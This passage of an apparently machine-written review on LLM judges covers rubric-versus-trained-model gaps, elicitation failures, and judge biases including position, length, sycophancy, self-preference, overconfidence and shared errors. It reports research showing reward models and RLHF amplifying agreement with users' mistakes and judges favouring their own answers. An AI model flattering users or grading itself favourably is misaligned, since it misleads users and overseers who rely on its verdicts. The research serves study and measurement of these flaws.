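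The share can be high even when both the criteria and the trained model predict the preference poorly. For accepted answers on a mathematics forum, the share is 92%, but the AUC is only 0.632 for the criteria and 0.644 for the trained model.

The second predictor is also more than a prompt, because the outcomes determined which criteria it used and how much each one counted. A developer who writes a rubric without such data has to guess both. The shares therefore show how well a written rubric works for someone who already has thousands of labelled examples.

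### Upvotes on short stories

One of the tasks with the largest gaps is predicting which stories readers upvote on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to a prompt.

| Predictor | AUC | Share of the trained model's result |
|---|---|---|
| Programs only | 0.609 | 37% |
| Programs and the first set of criteria | 0.650 | 51% |
| After further searches for criteria | 0.665 | 57% |
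| Trained model | 0.792 | 100% |

The strongest criteria include whether the story reads aloud without stumbles and whether small tensions keep the reader turning pages. They sound like sensible editorial advice, but they miss a good deal. One upvoted horror story contains the line "The creatures were all smiles." The trained model gave the story an 81% chance of having been upvoted, while the criteria gave it 18%.

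When the trained model and the criteria chose different stories from the same group, the trained model chose the readers' favourite 1.5 times as often as the criteria did. For citations of research papers, the ratio was 4.4 to 1.

Written criteria did best on experts' selections and worst on popular votes. In fiction, there was no gap for a best-of list. In peer review, the articulable share was 64% for papers chosen for a special presentation, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. Across tasks, the gap tended to grow with the number of people whose judgements make up the outcome (correlation 0.46).

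### Estimating the value of missing criteria

The obvious objection is that the researchers may have overlooked some good criteria. Spangher and colleagues estimated how much the missing ones could be worth with a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. If most of the criteria proposed in the latest round of searching are new, many more probably remain. The bound is

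value of missing criteria ≤ G · μ / (1 − μ)

G is the improvement in AUC from the search so far, and μ is the share of the last round's proposals that were new. For the stories, G was 0.015 and μ was 0.367, so further searching should raise the AUC by at most 0.009, from 0.665 to 0.674, which is still far below 0.792.

The formula assumes that the search finds the most valuable criteria first. A rare but very valuable criterion would violate this assumption, so Spangher and colleagues also calculate how valuable a single missing criterion would have to be to close the gap.

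The researchers tested the bound by cutting seven searches short at 30 points and comparing the bound with what the rest of each search added. A footnote in the paper reports that the bound held at all 30 points, but the detailed results show that it held at 18, with two borderline cases. Most of the failures came early in a search, when there was little to extrapolate from.

As a harder test of the bound, Spangher and colleagues ran three other published search methods on the same stories and added the resulting criteria to their own. The AUC rose by 0.038 to 0.703, more than the 0.009 the bound allowed. The gain exceeded the bound on ten of the 13 tasks that had one, so the bound seems to limit what one search procedure would still find, rather than what can be put into words.

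With the extra criteria, the articulable share for stories rises from 57% to about 70%. Counting both the extra criteria and the bound, the average share that the criteria miss across the 13 tasks falls from 38% to 21%. A gap remains on most of these tasks, but its size depends heavily on how thoroughly one searches for criteria.

The gap may also be larger with more training data. Spangher and colleagues varied the amount of training data on two tasks, and on both the trained model was still improving and extending its lead over the criteria when the data ran out.

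### Weak judges and spurious cues

The gap does not seem to come mainly from a weak judge applying good criteria badly, because replacing the judge made little difference. On two tasks, combining seven judges raised the AUC by only about 0.005. Rewriting the criteria to suit each judge helped most on paper acceptance, where it raised the AUC by 0.05, to 0.694, compared with 0.777 for the trained model.

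These checks make a weak judge less likely but don't rule it out. The researchers excluded reasoning models because their method reads each score from a single token, so the judges couldn't reason before scoring. Mahan and colleagues' judge did reason first, with good results. Also, no expert in these fields wrote a rubric for the study.

The trained model's lead might also come from cues unrelated to quality. On r/WritingPrompts, early stories get more readers, and a predictor that used only the time and order of posting reached 0.829, better than the trained model. A story's text can contain clues to when it was posted. When Spangher and colleagues compared only stories posted at similar points in the order, the gap shrank by about 30%.

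They also removed the influence of 70 suspect features, such as the number of blank lines and dialogue marks, from the trained model's scores. This lowered its AUC from 0.792 to 0.737, which is still higher than any AUC the criteria achieved. But the trained model stayed ahead of the criteria in only three of the 13 tasks where they made this correction. They consider the other ten uninformative because the correction also removes real quality that correlates with a suspect feature (longer stories may also be better). That is a fair point, but while the gap is well supported for story upvotes and citations, it is much less certain elsewhere.

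Tacit knowledge is philosophers' term for knowledge that people have but can't put into words. Spangher and colleagues don't claim to have measured it. Their tests only rule out other explanations one at a time, and they write that the gap is "not shown to be tacit knowledge as a person holds it".

One of their experiments suggests that knowing what readers value is harder than describing a story. The judge wrote a 60-word description of each story without seeing the votes, and the researchers trained a model on the descriptions instead of the stories. Its AUC was 0.771, compared with 0.802 for a model trained on the same number of full stories. The descriptions kept 77% of the trained model's lead over the criteria. In a smaller test, removing all evaluative language from the descriptions made little difference, so a flat plot summary contained most of the useful information. But the model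 still needed tens of thousands of votes to learn which plots readers like.

### One direct question

A prompt can also leave out the criteria and rely on what the model has already learned. Spangher and colleagues asked their judge directly whether each text would have the favourable outcome. The table compares the AUC of the judge's answers with that of the other two approaches.

| Task | Programs and criteria | One direct question | Trained model |
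|---|---|---|---|
| Citations of research papers | 0.724 | 0.835 | 0.884 |
| Upvotes on jokes | 0.721 | 0.724 | 0.747 |
| Upvotes on stories | 0.665 | 0.607 | 0.792 |

For citations, asking the judge one question worked much better than a long list of criteria fitted to the outcomes, so the judge evidently associated "highly cited" with something the list had missed. For jokes, the question did nearly as well as a model trained on the votes. It did poorly for stories, either because the judge associates popularity with different qualities from those the forum's readers like, or because it can't recognise a popular story without examples.

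Part of the success may come from memorisation. The papers include *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, one of the best known in machine learning, and a judge may rate it highly because it is famous, without assessing it. Popular jokes are also copied all over the web. Spangher and colleagues couldn't rule out memorisation on either task.

They first took the result as evidence that the missing part of the preference can be stated, but withdrew that reading because a yes-or-no answer does not put that part into words. This matters less to someone choosing between a prompt and training, because a prompt can work without anyone stating the standard, as long as the model already has it.

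### When another feature is more salient

Stating the standard may also fail, because the model can respond to a different feature of the text. Canavan and colleagues tested this on the base model Llama 3.1 8B, using several elicitation methods that had no correct labels for the task. Some were prompts, and others were probes, which read a verdict from the model's internal activity.

In the first test, the model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem. The researchers added an irrelevant feature to one of the solutions at random.

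| Added feature | Change in accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor agrees with the solution's answer | A fall of more than 10 points |
| Extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Within 5 points |
| Past or future tense | Within 2 points |

All three features were equally useless for finding the correct solution. Canavan and colleagues think the professor's opinion did the most damage because it was the most salient to the model.

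The second test used political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each has a label for factual accuracy and another for political leaning, and the two are uncorrelated. In one prompt, the model had to answer true or false to the claim that the statement is politically left-wing. In the other, the claim was that the statement is factually correct. With the political prompt, every method followed political leaning more closely than accuracy, as it should. With the accuracy prompt, nearly every method still followed political leaning more closely. The only exceptions were ensembles that combined many directions in the model's internal activity.

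This result also has an innocent explanation. Political leaning is usually visible in the wording, but checking a claim about unemployment requires facts that a small model may not have. A model that lacks those facts has to rely almost entirely on the wording.

The third test avoided this problem because both features were visible in the text. It used comments from news sites, with one prompt about whether a comment was toxic and another about whether it was sexually explicit. Even when the prompt was about sexual explicitness, all but one method gave verdicts that matched the toxicity labels about as well as, or better than, the explicitness labels. The exception was bootstrapping, which uses the model's own answers as examples. No method passed both tests, because bootstrapping had failed on the political statements and the ensembles that succeeded there failed on the comments.

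*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened "despite the fact that we are using a prompt that clearly states" the desired concept. According to their summary, after bootstrapping on a mixture of mathematics and political opinions with a prompt that ended with "I think this claim is", Llama 3.1 70B classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. Opinions have no correct answer, so the model had used a standard of its own.

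Earlier work explains why probes are prone to this error. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) examined a method that looks for a direction in the model's activity along which a statement and its opposite get opposite values. Truth has this property, but the paper proves that arbitrary features can have it too. A talk of the same title gives an example with an invented character, Alice, an anti-capitalist who answers wrongly about companies and correctly about everything else. When the text included Alice, about half of the probes learned her opinion instead of the truth.

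Canavan and colleagues used base models without any reasoning, so their experiments don't show that a modern prompted judge would confuse toxicity with explicitness. If post-training teaches a model to apply a stated criterion, an instruct model should do much better on the same prompts. The datasets are public, so this would be easy to test.

### Which standards need examples

If the problem is salience, a few well-chosen examples may be enough. Suppose a model tends to call left-wing statements true, and might be judging either political leaning or accuracy. A false left-wing statement labelled "false" and a true right-wing one labelled "true" would fit only accuracy. Examples on which the two standards agree wouldn't help, however many there were.

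Learning the taste of a large group of readers takes far more examples. On r/WritingPrompts, a model reached an AUC of about 0.71 when trained on 6,000 stories, 0.787 with 24,000, and 0.802 with nearly 77,000. No prompt has room for that many stories, and the gains were only beginning to shrink at the largest training size.

Some standards also depend on what the group has already seen. One proposed criterion for jokes was whether regular readers would find the move too easy or overused, and the judge labeled 99% of the jokes that way. The criterion is easy to state, but a judge that sees one joke at a time has no information about what that forum's readers have seen too often. For citations, giving the criteria-based predictor the outcomes of similar papers closed 46% of its gap to the trained model. The same addition didn't help with jokes, so showing a judge similar cases doesn't always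 work.

Local standards can be easier to put into words than they first appear. Spangher and colleagues predicted which posts moderators would remove from nine Reddit communities, using the same criteria and the same judge for all nine. For the four communities with longer posts, a shared set of weights on the criteria gave an AUC of 0.606, while separate weights for each community gave between 0.696 and 0.837. So much of what had looked impossible to state was disagreement between communities about which criteria mattered. But the weights came from thousands of past removals in each community, which a newcomer writing a prompt wouldn't have. Separate weights also didn't help on eight other tasks, including stories divided by genre.

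A prompt may be enough when the standard is widely shared. A base model judging chat answers gained little from correct labels in its prompt, and asking directly about jokes worked nearly as well as training on the votes. A company with its own house style, or a forum with its own sense of humour, should expect to supply examples or train a judge.

A standard learned in training can go out of date, a problem that written criteria mostly avoid. Spangher and colleagues trained a model on press releases up to 2021 and tested whether it could predict which later ones news outlets picked up. Its AUC was 0.066 lower than that of a model trained on all years, and it scored below the written criteria. The drop was 0.042 for a model trained on older jokes, but about 0.01 or less for paper acceptance and the most-read news articles, so a developer would have to check how quickly a given standard changes.

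## Which judging errors come from which stage of training

If raters tend to pick longer answers, or answers that agree with the person asking, a model trained on their choices can learn to do the same. But a model may also have judging errors before preference training, because of its architecture or its pretraining text. The best way to locate the source of an error would be to measure it in the same model before and after every stage of training. Researchers have done this for only a few of the known biases, so much of the evidence is indirect.

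### Position

A judge has position bias if it tends to favour whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second. The usual test shows the judge every pair in both orders. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this for 1,120 pairs with three smaller instruct models. Llama 3 8B gave inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of pairs, Qwen3 4B on 44.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 25.3%. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, where one model had written all the answers. People did no better, with an inconsistency rate of 33% on the harder tasks. Like the first study, *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested judges without the option of a tie. It found that DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the same position twice in up to 53% of pairs.

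Inconsistency can also come from uncertainty. A judge that picks at random will contradict itself on half of all pairs without favouring either position. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) therefore measures how far the first answer's share of the verdicts is from 50%. A judge that contradicts itself on 40% of pairs gets 0 on this measure if half of those contradictions favour the first position, and 0.2 if all of them do. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 0.002, so most of its contradictions in the other study were probably close calls. Qwen3 8B had the strongest lean, at 0.192.

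*Bits or permutations?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for multiple-choice questions. Across 41 model versions, how often the order of the options changed a model's answer depended on the model's accuracy and uncertainty, while the direction of the change depended on its general preference for certain option letters.

Part of the position bias probably comes from the architecture. Most language models have a causal mask, so each token can draw only on the tokens before it, and early tokens influence more of the later computation. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) found that the mask alone biases a network towards the start of its input, and that patterns in the training data matter too. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) describes a method that removes the mask between the texts being compared and improves judging without retraining. If the mask is a cause, base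 models must already have some position bias.

However, some current judges favour the second answer. In *BayesJudge* (2026), 908 of Claude Haiku 4.5's results depended on the order of the answers. It chose the second answer both times in 794 of them and the first answer both times in one. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second answer, by 273 to 27. A bias towards the start can't explain this, so something in these models' training probably reversed it, though it is unclear at which stage.

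The data on base models don't show whether post-training adds to order bias. When Li and colleagues swapped the options, Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell by 8.6 points, so order affects at least that base model, but total accuracy doesn't measure how strongly the model favors one position. Counting the pairs on which swapping the options changes the chosen answer, in a base model and its instruct version, would settle the question.

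Judge training can add its own position bias. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) warned that training on pairs might teach a model to favour the first answer, and randomised the order to prevent this. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that RRM-7B, a trained judge, had an accuracy of 75.8% on one benchmark with the answers in one order and 29.6% with them in the other. A judge trained with randomised orders was much more stable. But without RRM-7B's results from before its judge training, we can't tell how much of the gap that training caused.

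### Length

Length bias means favouring a longer answer when the extra text adds nothing. A correlation between length and verdicts doesn't prove length bias, because longer answers are often more complete. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length bias from a preference for completeness by expanding one answer in some pairs and cutting one short in others. Three of the five judges, including a Llama model, favoured the expanded answers. Claude favoured the shorter ones, and GPT-4o was roughly neutral. All five usually picked the complete answer over the truncated one, with accuracies from 88% to 100%. All five have been through post-training, so post-training doesn't always produce length bias.

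Preference data are still a likely source of the bias toward longer answers. In AlpacaFarm's human comparisons, the preferred answers are usually longer, and a reward model can lower its loss on such pairs by rewarding length itself. DPO carries the same risk. *RLearner-LLM* (2026) cites a formal analysis that found DPO systematically conflates the length of an explanation with its quality.

The RM-Bench results fit this explanation. When the worse answer had the more impressive style, the best trained reward model lost far more accuracy than a model given a simple yes-or-no prompt. The prompted model had also gone through preference training, so the comparison suggests only that training a reward model adds to the problem.

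In base models, the direction of length bias depends on how researchers collect the verdict. Scoring by total log-likelihood favours short answers, but it is less clear whether a base model prefers shorter or longer answers when it has to choose between the letters A and B. Li and colleagues kept the two responses at about the same length, which suited their purpose but leaves this question open.

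### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to support a user's view even when it is wrong. A sycophantic judge gives a higher score to an answer that confirms the user's mistake than to one that corrects it.

Base models already have something like this weakness. In Canavan and colleagues' experiment, a professor's endorsement of a random solution misled Llama 3.1 8B. Deferring to a professor differs somewhat from agreeing with a user, but in both cases someone's opinion affects a verdict that should depend only on the answer.

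Preference training can then strengthen the tendency to agree with a user's mistake, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when it does. The analysis starts from the formula for the best possible model after RLHF, which multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If every answer that agrees with the mistake gets a reward 0.1 higher than every answer that corrects it, and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by e, or about 2.7. A model that agreed 20% of the time would now agree 40% of the time. One that agreed 1% of the time would still agree less than 3% of the time, so training has little effect where the starting model already gives the correct answer a high probability.

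The reward gap depends on how raters choose between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. If the Bradley-Terry model fits their choices, the average reward is higher for agreeing answers exactly when this quantity is positive:

B = average of ln[P / (1 − P)]

P is the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing answer, and the average covers all such pairs. Because B averages log-odds, a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the mistake is dangerous. Agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons overall. But B is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward model will favour corrections on average.

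Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. For roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. Drawing more responses and keeping the one with the highest reward made sycophancy more common on those questions and rarer on the others. A model trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic than its supervised version.

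This is good evidence that preference training can amplify sycophancy and that many reward models, which are themselves judges, are biased toward it. It doesn't prove that the bias came from the raters. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, after controlling for truthfulness. But the new experiment used finished reward models, and part of their bias may have come from the models they were built on. Researchers could separate the two sources by training reward models from the same starting model, some on comparisons with the raters' bias and some on comparisons without it.

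Shapira and colleagues also suggest that the problem is worse when people rate answers to their own questions, because they share any misconception in the question. They haven't tested this yet.

### The judge's own answers

Self-preference means rating one's own answers above equally good answers from other models. A judge may also give its own answers high scores because they are better, so *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the judge's verdicts with those of three outside models. For example, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The outside judges gave them 54.5%, so Qwen had slightly underrated its own answers.

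Chen and colleagues also tested base models, with two worked examples in the prompt. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B overrated its own answers by 25.6 percentage points, and the instruct version by 0.2. They conclude that self-preference exists after pretraining and that post-training doesn't necessarily make it worse.

However, the base model's figure may mostly reflect random guessing. Suppose outside judges give a model's answers a win rate of 25%. If that model judged at random, it would give its own answers a win rate of 50%, and so appear to overrate itself by 25 points without favouring them.

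Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues introduced a control for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026). On questions where the judge's own answer is worse than a reference answer, they record the probability that the judge picks its own. They then replace the judge's answer with another model's inferior answer and record the probability that the judge picks that one. Only the difference between the two probabilities counts as self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported.

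The table shows results for Qwen2.5 instruct models on AlpacaEval questions, in percentage points.

| Model size | Picks its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8 | −0.2 |
| 7B | 37.6 | 4.9 |
| 14B | 24.9 | 9.2 |
| 32B | 22.3 | 11.9 |

The smallest model was guessing. The larger ones made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes involved favouring their own answers. This explains why Chen and colleagues found less self-preference in larger models, while Roytburg and colleagues found more. Running the same control on base models would show whether any of Llama's 25.6 points was real.

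The remaining bias may originate in pretraining. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that judges gave higher scores to text with low perplexity, meaning text they could easily predict, regardless of who wrote it. A model can usually predict its own answers easily. Nik Khah and Bahreini's results are consistent with an origin in pretraining, since training hardly changed their models' default preference for predictable stories.

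Newer results suggest familiarity is only part of the explanation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared texts that were all highly predictable to the judge. The judges still favoured their own answers on coding problems (a ratio of 1.48, where 1 means no bias), but hardly at all on medical questions (1.03). On coding, the ratio was 1.88 for answers the judges recognised as their own. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found only a slight link between perplexity and verdicts on answers in different languages. The judge also tended to favour English answers over Chinese ones when both were equally predictable.

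Post-training can affect self-preference through the style it teaches. Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same lively style, which cut the base Llama 8B's overrating of itself from 18.7 points to 7.2. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same conversations, the models overrated themselves by 2.1 and 1.1 points. The official instruct versions, which had different post-training, overrated themselves by 6.1 and 7.6 points, so part of the bias seems to depend on how each developer post-trains its models.

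### Leanings inherited from the base model

A reward model starts out as a language model, and preference training doesn't erase everything it learned before. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as a reply to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based ones to words about relationships, such as "love". The token probabilities of the pretrained models showed the same contrast.

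Christian and colleagues then trained reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two reward models narrowed at first but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. Overcoming most of the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. A reward model built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000.

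This is the clearest evidence that a judge can inherit a leaning from pretraining, because both models had the same preference data. But one-word replies are very different from ordinary answers, and it is unclear how much such a leaning would affect a comparison of, say, two explanations of a tax rule.

Other biases follow a similar pattern. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number influences an estimate. They fine-tuned two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each other's instruction data. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data.

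A base model may also pass a bias test but have a hidden bias that appears after fine-tuning. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, the base versions of OLMo and T5 scored close to zero. After their original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50.

Preference training itself may change such biases very little. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) tested the small model OLMo 2 1B for social stereotypes during post-training. The model scored 0.591 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.599 after DPO and 0.594 after reinforcement learning. Neither study tested its models as judges.

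### Overconfidence

Preference training can also make a judge too sure of its verdicts. The main evidence comes from Kadavath and colleagues (2022), who found that a model was badly calibrated after RLHF until they flattened its probabilities.

The formula for RLHF shows how training can make a judge overconfident without changing its accuracy. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, β (the weight of the KL penalty) is 0.1, and a well-calibrated judge gives verdict A a probability of 70%. The expected reward is then 0.7 for choosing A and 0.3 for choosing B. Training multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.4/0.1), or about 55, which raises its probability to 99%. The judge still picks A, so it is as accurate as before, but it now gives 99% probability to a verdict that has a 70% chance of being correct.

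The same calculation shows that such a simple repair can work because the distorted probabilities still indicate which verdicts were doubtful. Dividing the logarithm of the odds by six brings the 99% back down to 69%. A verdict that started at 60% returns to 60%, and one that started at 90% returns to about 85%.

Ordinary RLHF rewards chat answers rather than verdicts, so its effect on a judge's confidence is less direct than in this example. Current models also go through longer and more varied post-training than the models behind the 2022 result, and their calibration as judges may have changed in either direction.

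### When judges make the same mistakes

Agreement between a chat model and a judge is less informative when their errors come from the same source. Suppose raters favour answers that agree with the user. A chat model trained on their choices will write more such answers, and a judge trained on the same choices will give them high scores. Those scores add no new evidence that the answers are good.

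Suppose two judges each pick the better answer in 80% of pairs. If their errors are independent, both are right in 64% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong in 4%. If they instead share most of their errors, both might be wrong in 15% of pairs and each wrong alone in another 5%.

| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 75% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 15% |
| They agree | 68% | 90% |
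| Correct when they agree | 94% | 83% |

The judges with shared errors agree far more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that a verdict is correct. Agreement from an independent judge raises confidence in a verdict from 80% to 94%, while agreement from a judge with similar errors raises it only to 83%.

Language models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

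These shared errors distort grading. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right, another model gets 60 right, and both are wrong on 15. If they give the same wrong answer on nine of those 15, the judge marks nine wrong answers as correct. It also marks five correct answers as wrong, because it got those questions wrong itself. The weaker model therefore scores 64 instead of 60. In the study's data, judges consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

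It isn't known how much of this overlap comes from pretraining and how much from post-training. Companies pretrain on much of the same web text, but they also use similar instruction data and sometimes train on each other's outputs. Some of the overlap may instead come from mistakes in the answer key, because two models that both give the right answer will both be marked wrong. This would happen most often with accurate models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a case with the same difficulty, in which two different kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Shared training and unstated labelling conventions were both possible causes, and the data couldn't separate them.

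Human raters can share errors too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias that checking their agreement with each other won't reveal. A judge trained on their choices could then agree closely with new raters from the same pool and repeat their mistakes.

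## How to decide whether a model's verdicts can be relied on

Two judges that make the same errors can agree and still be wrong, so a second judge isn't enough to check the first. A user also needs human labels, and can run some tests that don't require labels. It helps to know beforehand how much a judge's accuracy depends on the prompt, because a bad result may come from the prompt's wording rather than the model.

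### How much the prompt changes

In *REIFE*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested 25 open models with each of 15 ways of prompting them to compare two answers, using four datasets with 1,030 human-labelled pairs. They use "base LLM" to mean the model that does the judging, rather than a model without post-training.

A plain prompt, which just asks for the better answer and gives a few rules against bias, averaged 66.2% across the models. The best alternative, in which the model analyses each answer separately before comparing them, averaged 67.9%. Having the model explain itself first didn't help, and neither did a vote over nine explanations. Staging a debate between several roles lowered the score by about 4 points. Scores varied far more between models than between prompts. With the plain prompt, Gemma 2B scored 49.6% and Llama 3.1 405B scored 84.5%, and the ranking of the models hardly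 changed from one prompt to another.

Elaborate prompts can lower a model's score. GPT-4o scored 85.7% with the plain prompt, but between 81.1% and 83.0% with the prompts from three popular benchmarks.

These small differences are consistent with the much larger effects of wording in other experiments, such as the 18 points that Wang and colleagues' 8B judge gained from a better prompt, because Liu and colleagues compared only prompts they had already refined until they worked well. Once a prompt works, a user will usually gain more from a stronger model than from refining the prompt further.

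Individual models gained more, between 2.5 and 9.4 points, when Liu and colleagues picked the best alternative prompt for each model and dataset. But they picked the prompts and measured the gain on the same pairs, which favours prompts that did well by chance. Suppose a user tries 15 prompts on 100 pairs, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 70%. If the prompts' errors were independent, the highest score would be about 78%. The real effect is smaller because prompts for the same model share many errors. Even so, a user should choose the prompt on one set of pairs and measure its accuracy on another.

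The same study provides a partial comparison of how models respond to the same judging prompts before and after ordinary preference training. Its 25 models include Tülu 2 in three sizes, with and without a DPO stage, which trains the model on comparisons of answers. At least in this family, that training barely improved the models' ability to compare answers themselves. Averaged over all 15 prompts, accuracy rose from 51.7% to 54.1% at 7 billion parameters, from 57.2% to 57.9% at 13 billion, and from 69.2% to 70.1% at 70 billion.

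### Averaging over possible scores

How a user collects the verdict can matter more than the wording of the prompt. In an example from *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, the judge's most likely score for each of two stories is 5 out of 5, a tie. Weighting every possible score by its probability gives averages of 3.84 and 3.31, so the first story wins. Across four judges and several formats, the average was more accurate than the most likely answer in 92 of 120 cases.

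Ties explain most of the difference. When Llama 3.1 8B scored answers from 1 to 9, its most likely scores tied on 35% of the pairs, and comparing average scores picked the right answer in 69% of those ties. Probabilities also help when the order of the answers affects the verdict. In one test where Llama could choose either answer or a tie, accuracy was 56.7% when a verdict was taken from each order and the two were combined, and 73.1% when the probabilities were combined before taking a verdict. Combining probabilities helped because Llama often gave its verdict a much higher probability in one order than in the other.

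Written reasoning can destroy this information. Once the judge has written an explanation that leads to a 7, it gives nearly all the probability to 7. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores on RewardBench was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. Llama's accuracy with averaged scores fell from 79.3% to 72.7% when it wrote an explanation. However, small models choosing between two answers were usually more accurate with an explanation. Without one, the accuracy of the trained judge Prometheus-2-7B on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%.

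The judges in that study were models from 2023 and 2024 that wrote short explanations. Some newer models judge better when they reason at length, so a user should try both.

### Swapping the order

A judge that contradicts itself must be wrong at least once, and a user can detect the contradiction without any labels. Feng and colleagues used this principle to build SAGE, a test suite of 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to a question in both orders. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easy version, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six in the hard version.

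SAGE measures how often swapping the order of the answers changes the verdict. It also checks whether the verdicts fit any ranking, which they can't if the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Feng and colleagues count how many of the 30 verdicts, at minimum, would have to change for all of them to fit a ranking, with ties allowed.

| Judge | Contradictory pairs, easy | Contradictory pairs, hard | Changes needed, hard |
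|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 4.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 12.6% | 38.8% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 8.9 |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% | 6.5 |

GPT-5-Chat's rate on hard pairs is much higher than the nearly one-quarter that the study's abstract gives for GPT-5. The human figures aren't quite comparable with the others because Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of a pair to different people. The 33.2% therefore shows how often two people disagreed, rather than how often one person was inconsistent.

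The ranking test adds little to the order swap. Each pair that gets contradictory verdicts when the order is swapped needs at least one change before the verdicts fit a ranking. Gemini contradicts itself on 25% of 15 pairs, which accounts for 3.75 of its 4.1 changes and leaves only about 0.3 for circular preferences. For Llama, the order swap accounts for 8.6 of the 8.9 changes. A user can therefore run the swap alone, which takes one extra verdict per pair.

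Judge training made five of the six models contradict themselves less often on the hard version. M-Prometheus-7B, for example, contradicted itself 52.8% of the time, compared with 81.5% for its starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. (Choosing at random between the first answer, the second and a tie would give 67%.) The exception was the 3-billion-parameter JudgeLRM, whose rate rose from 68.7% to 75.7%. The best of the six had a rate of 44.0%, still worse than Qwen3 4B, a newer, smaller model given only a prompt.

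Consistency doesn't prove accuracy, since a judge that always prefers the longer answer will pick the same one in either order. But across the 13 general-purpose models in the study, the less consistent ones also tended to make more errors on labelled pairs (a rank correlation of 0.89), so the order swap is a good way to reject judges.

In SAGE, Feng and colleagues suspected that judges change their criteria from pair to pair, so they had a judge write one rubric per question and use it for all 15 pairs. This reduced contradictions by 16%. They also compared each judge's scores for single answers with its pairwise verdicts. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two agreed on 68.5% of easy pairs and 32.5% of hard ones. Ties in the scores may explain part of the mismatch, but a user who validates a judge in one format can't assume it works in the other.

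### Reversing the scale

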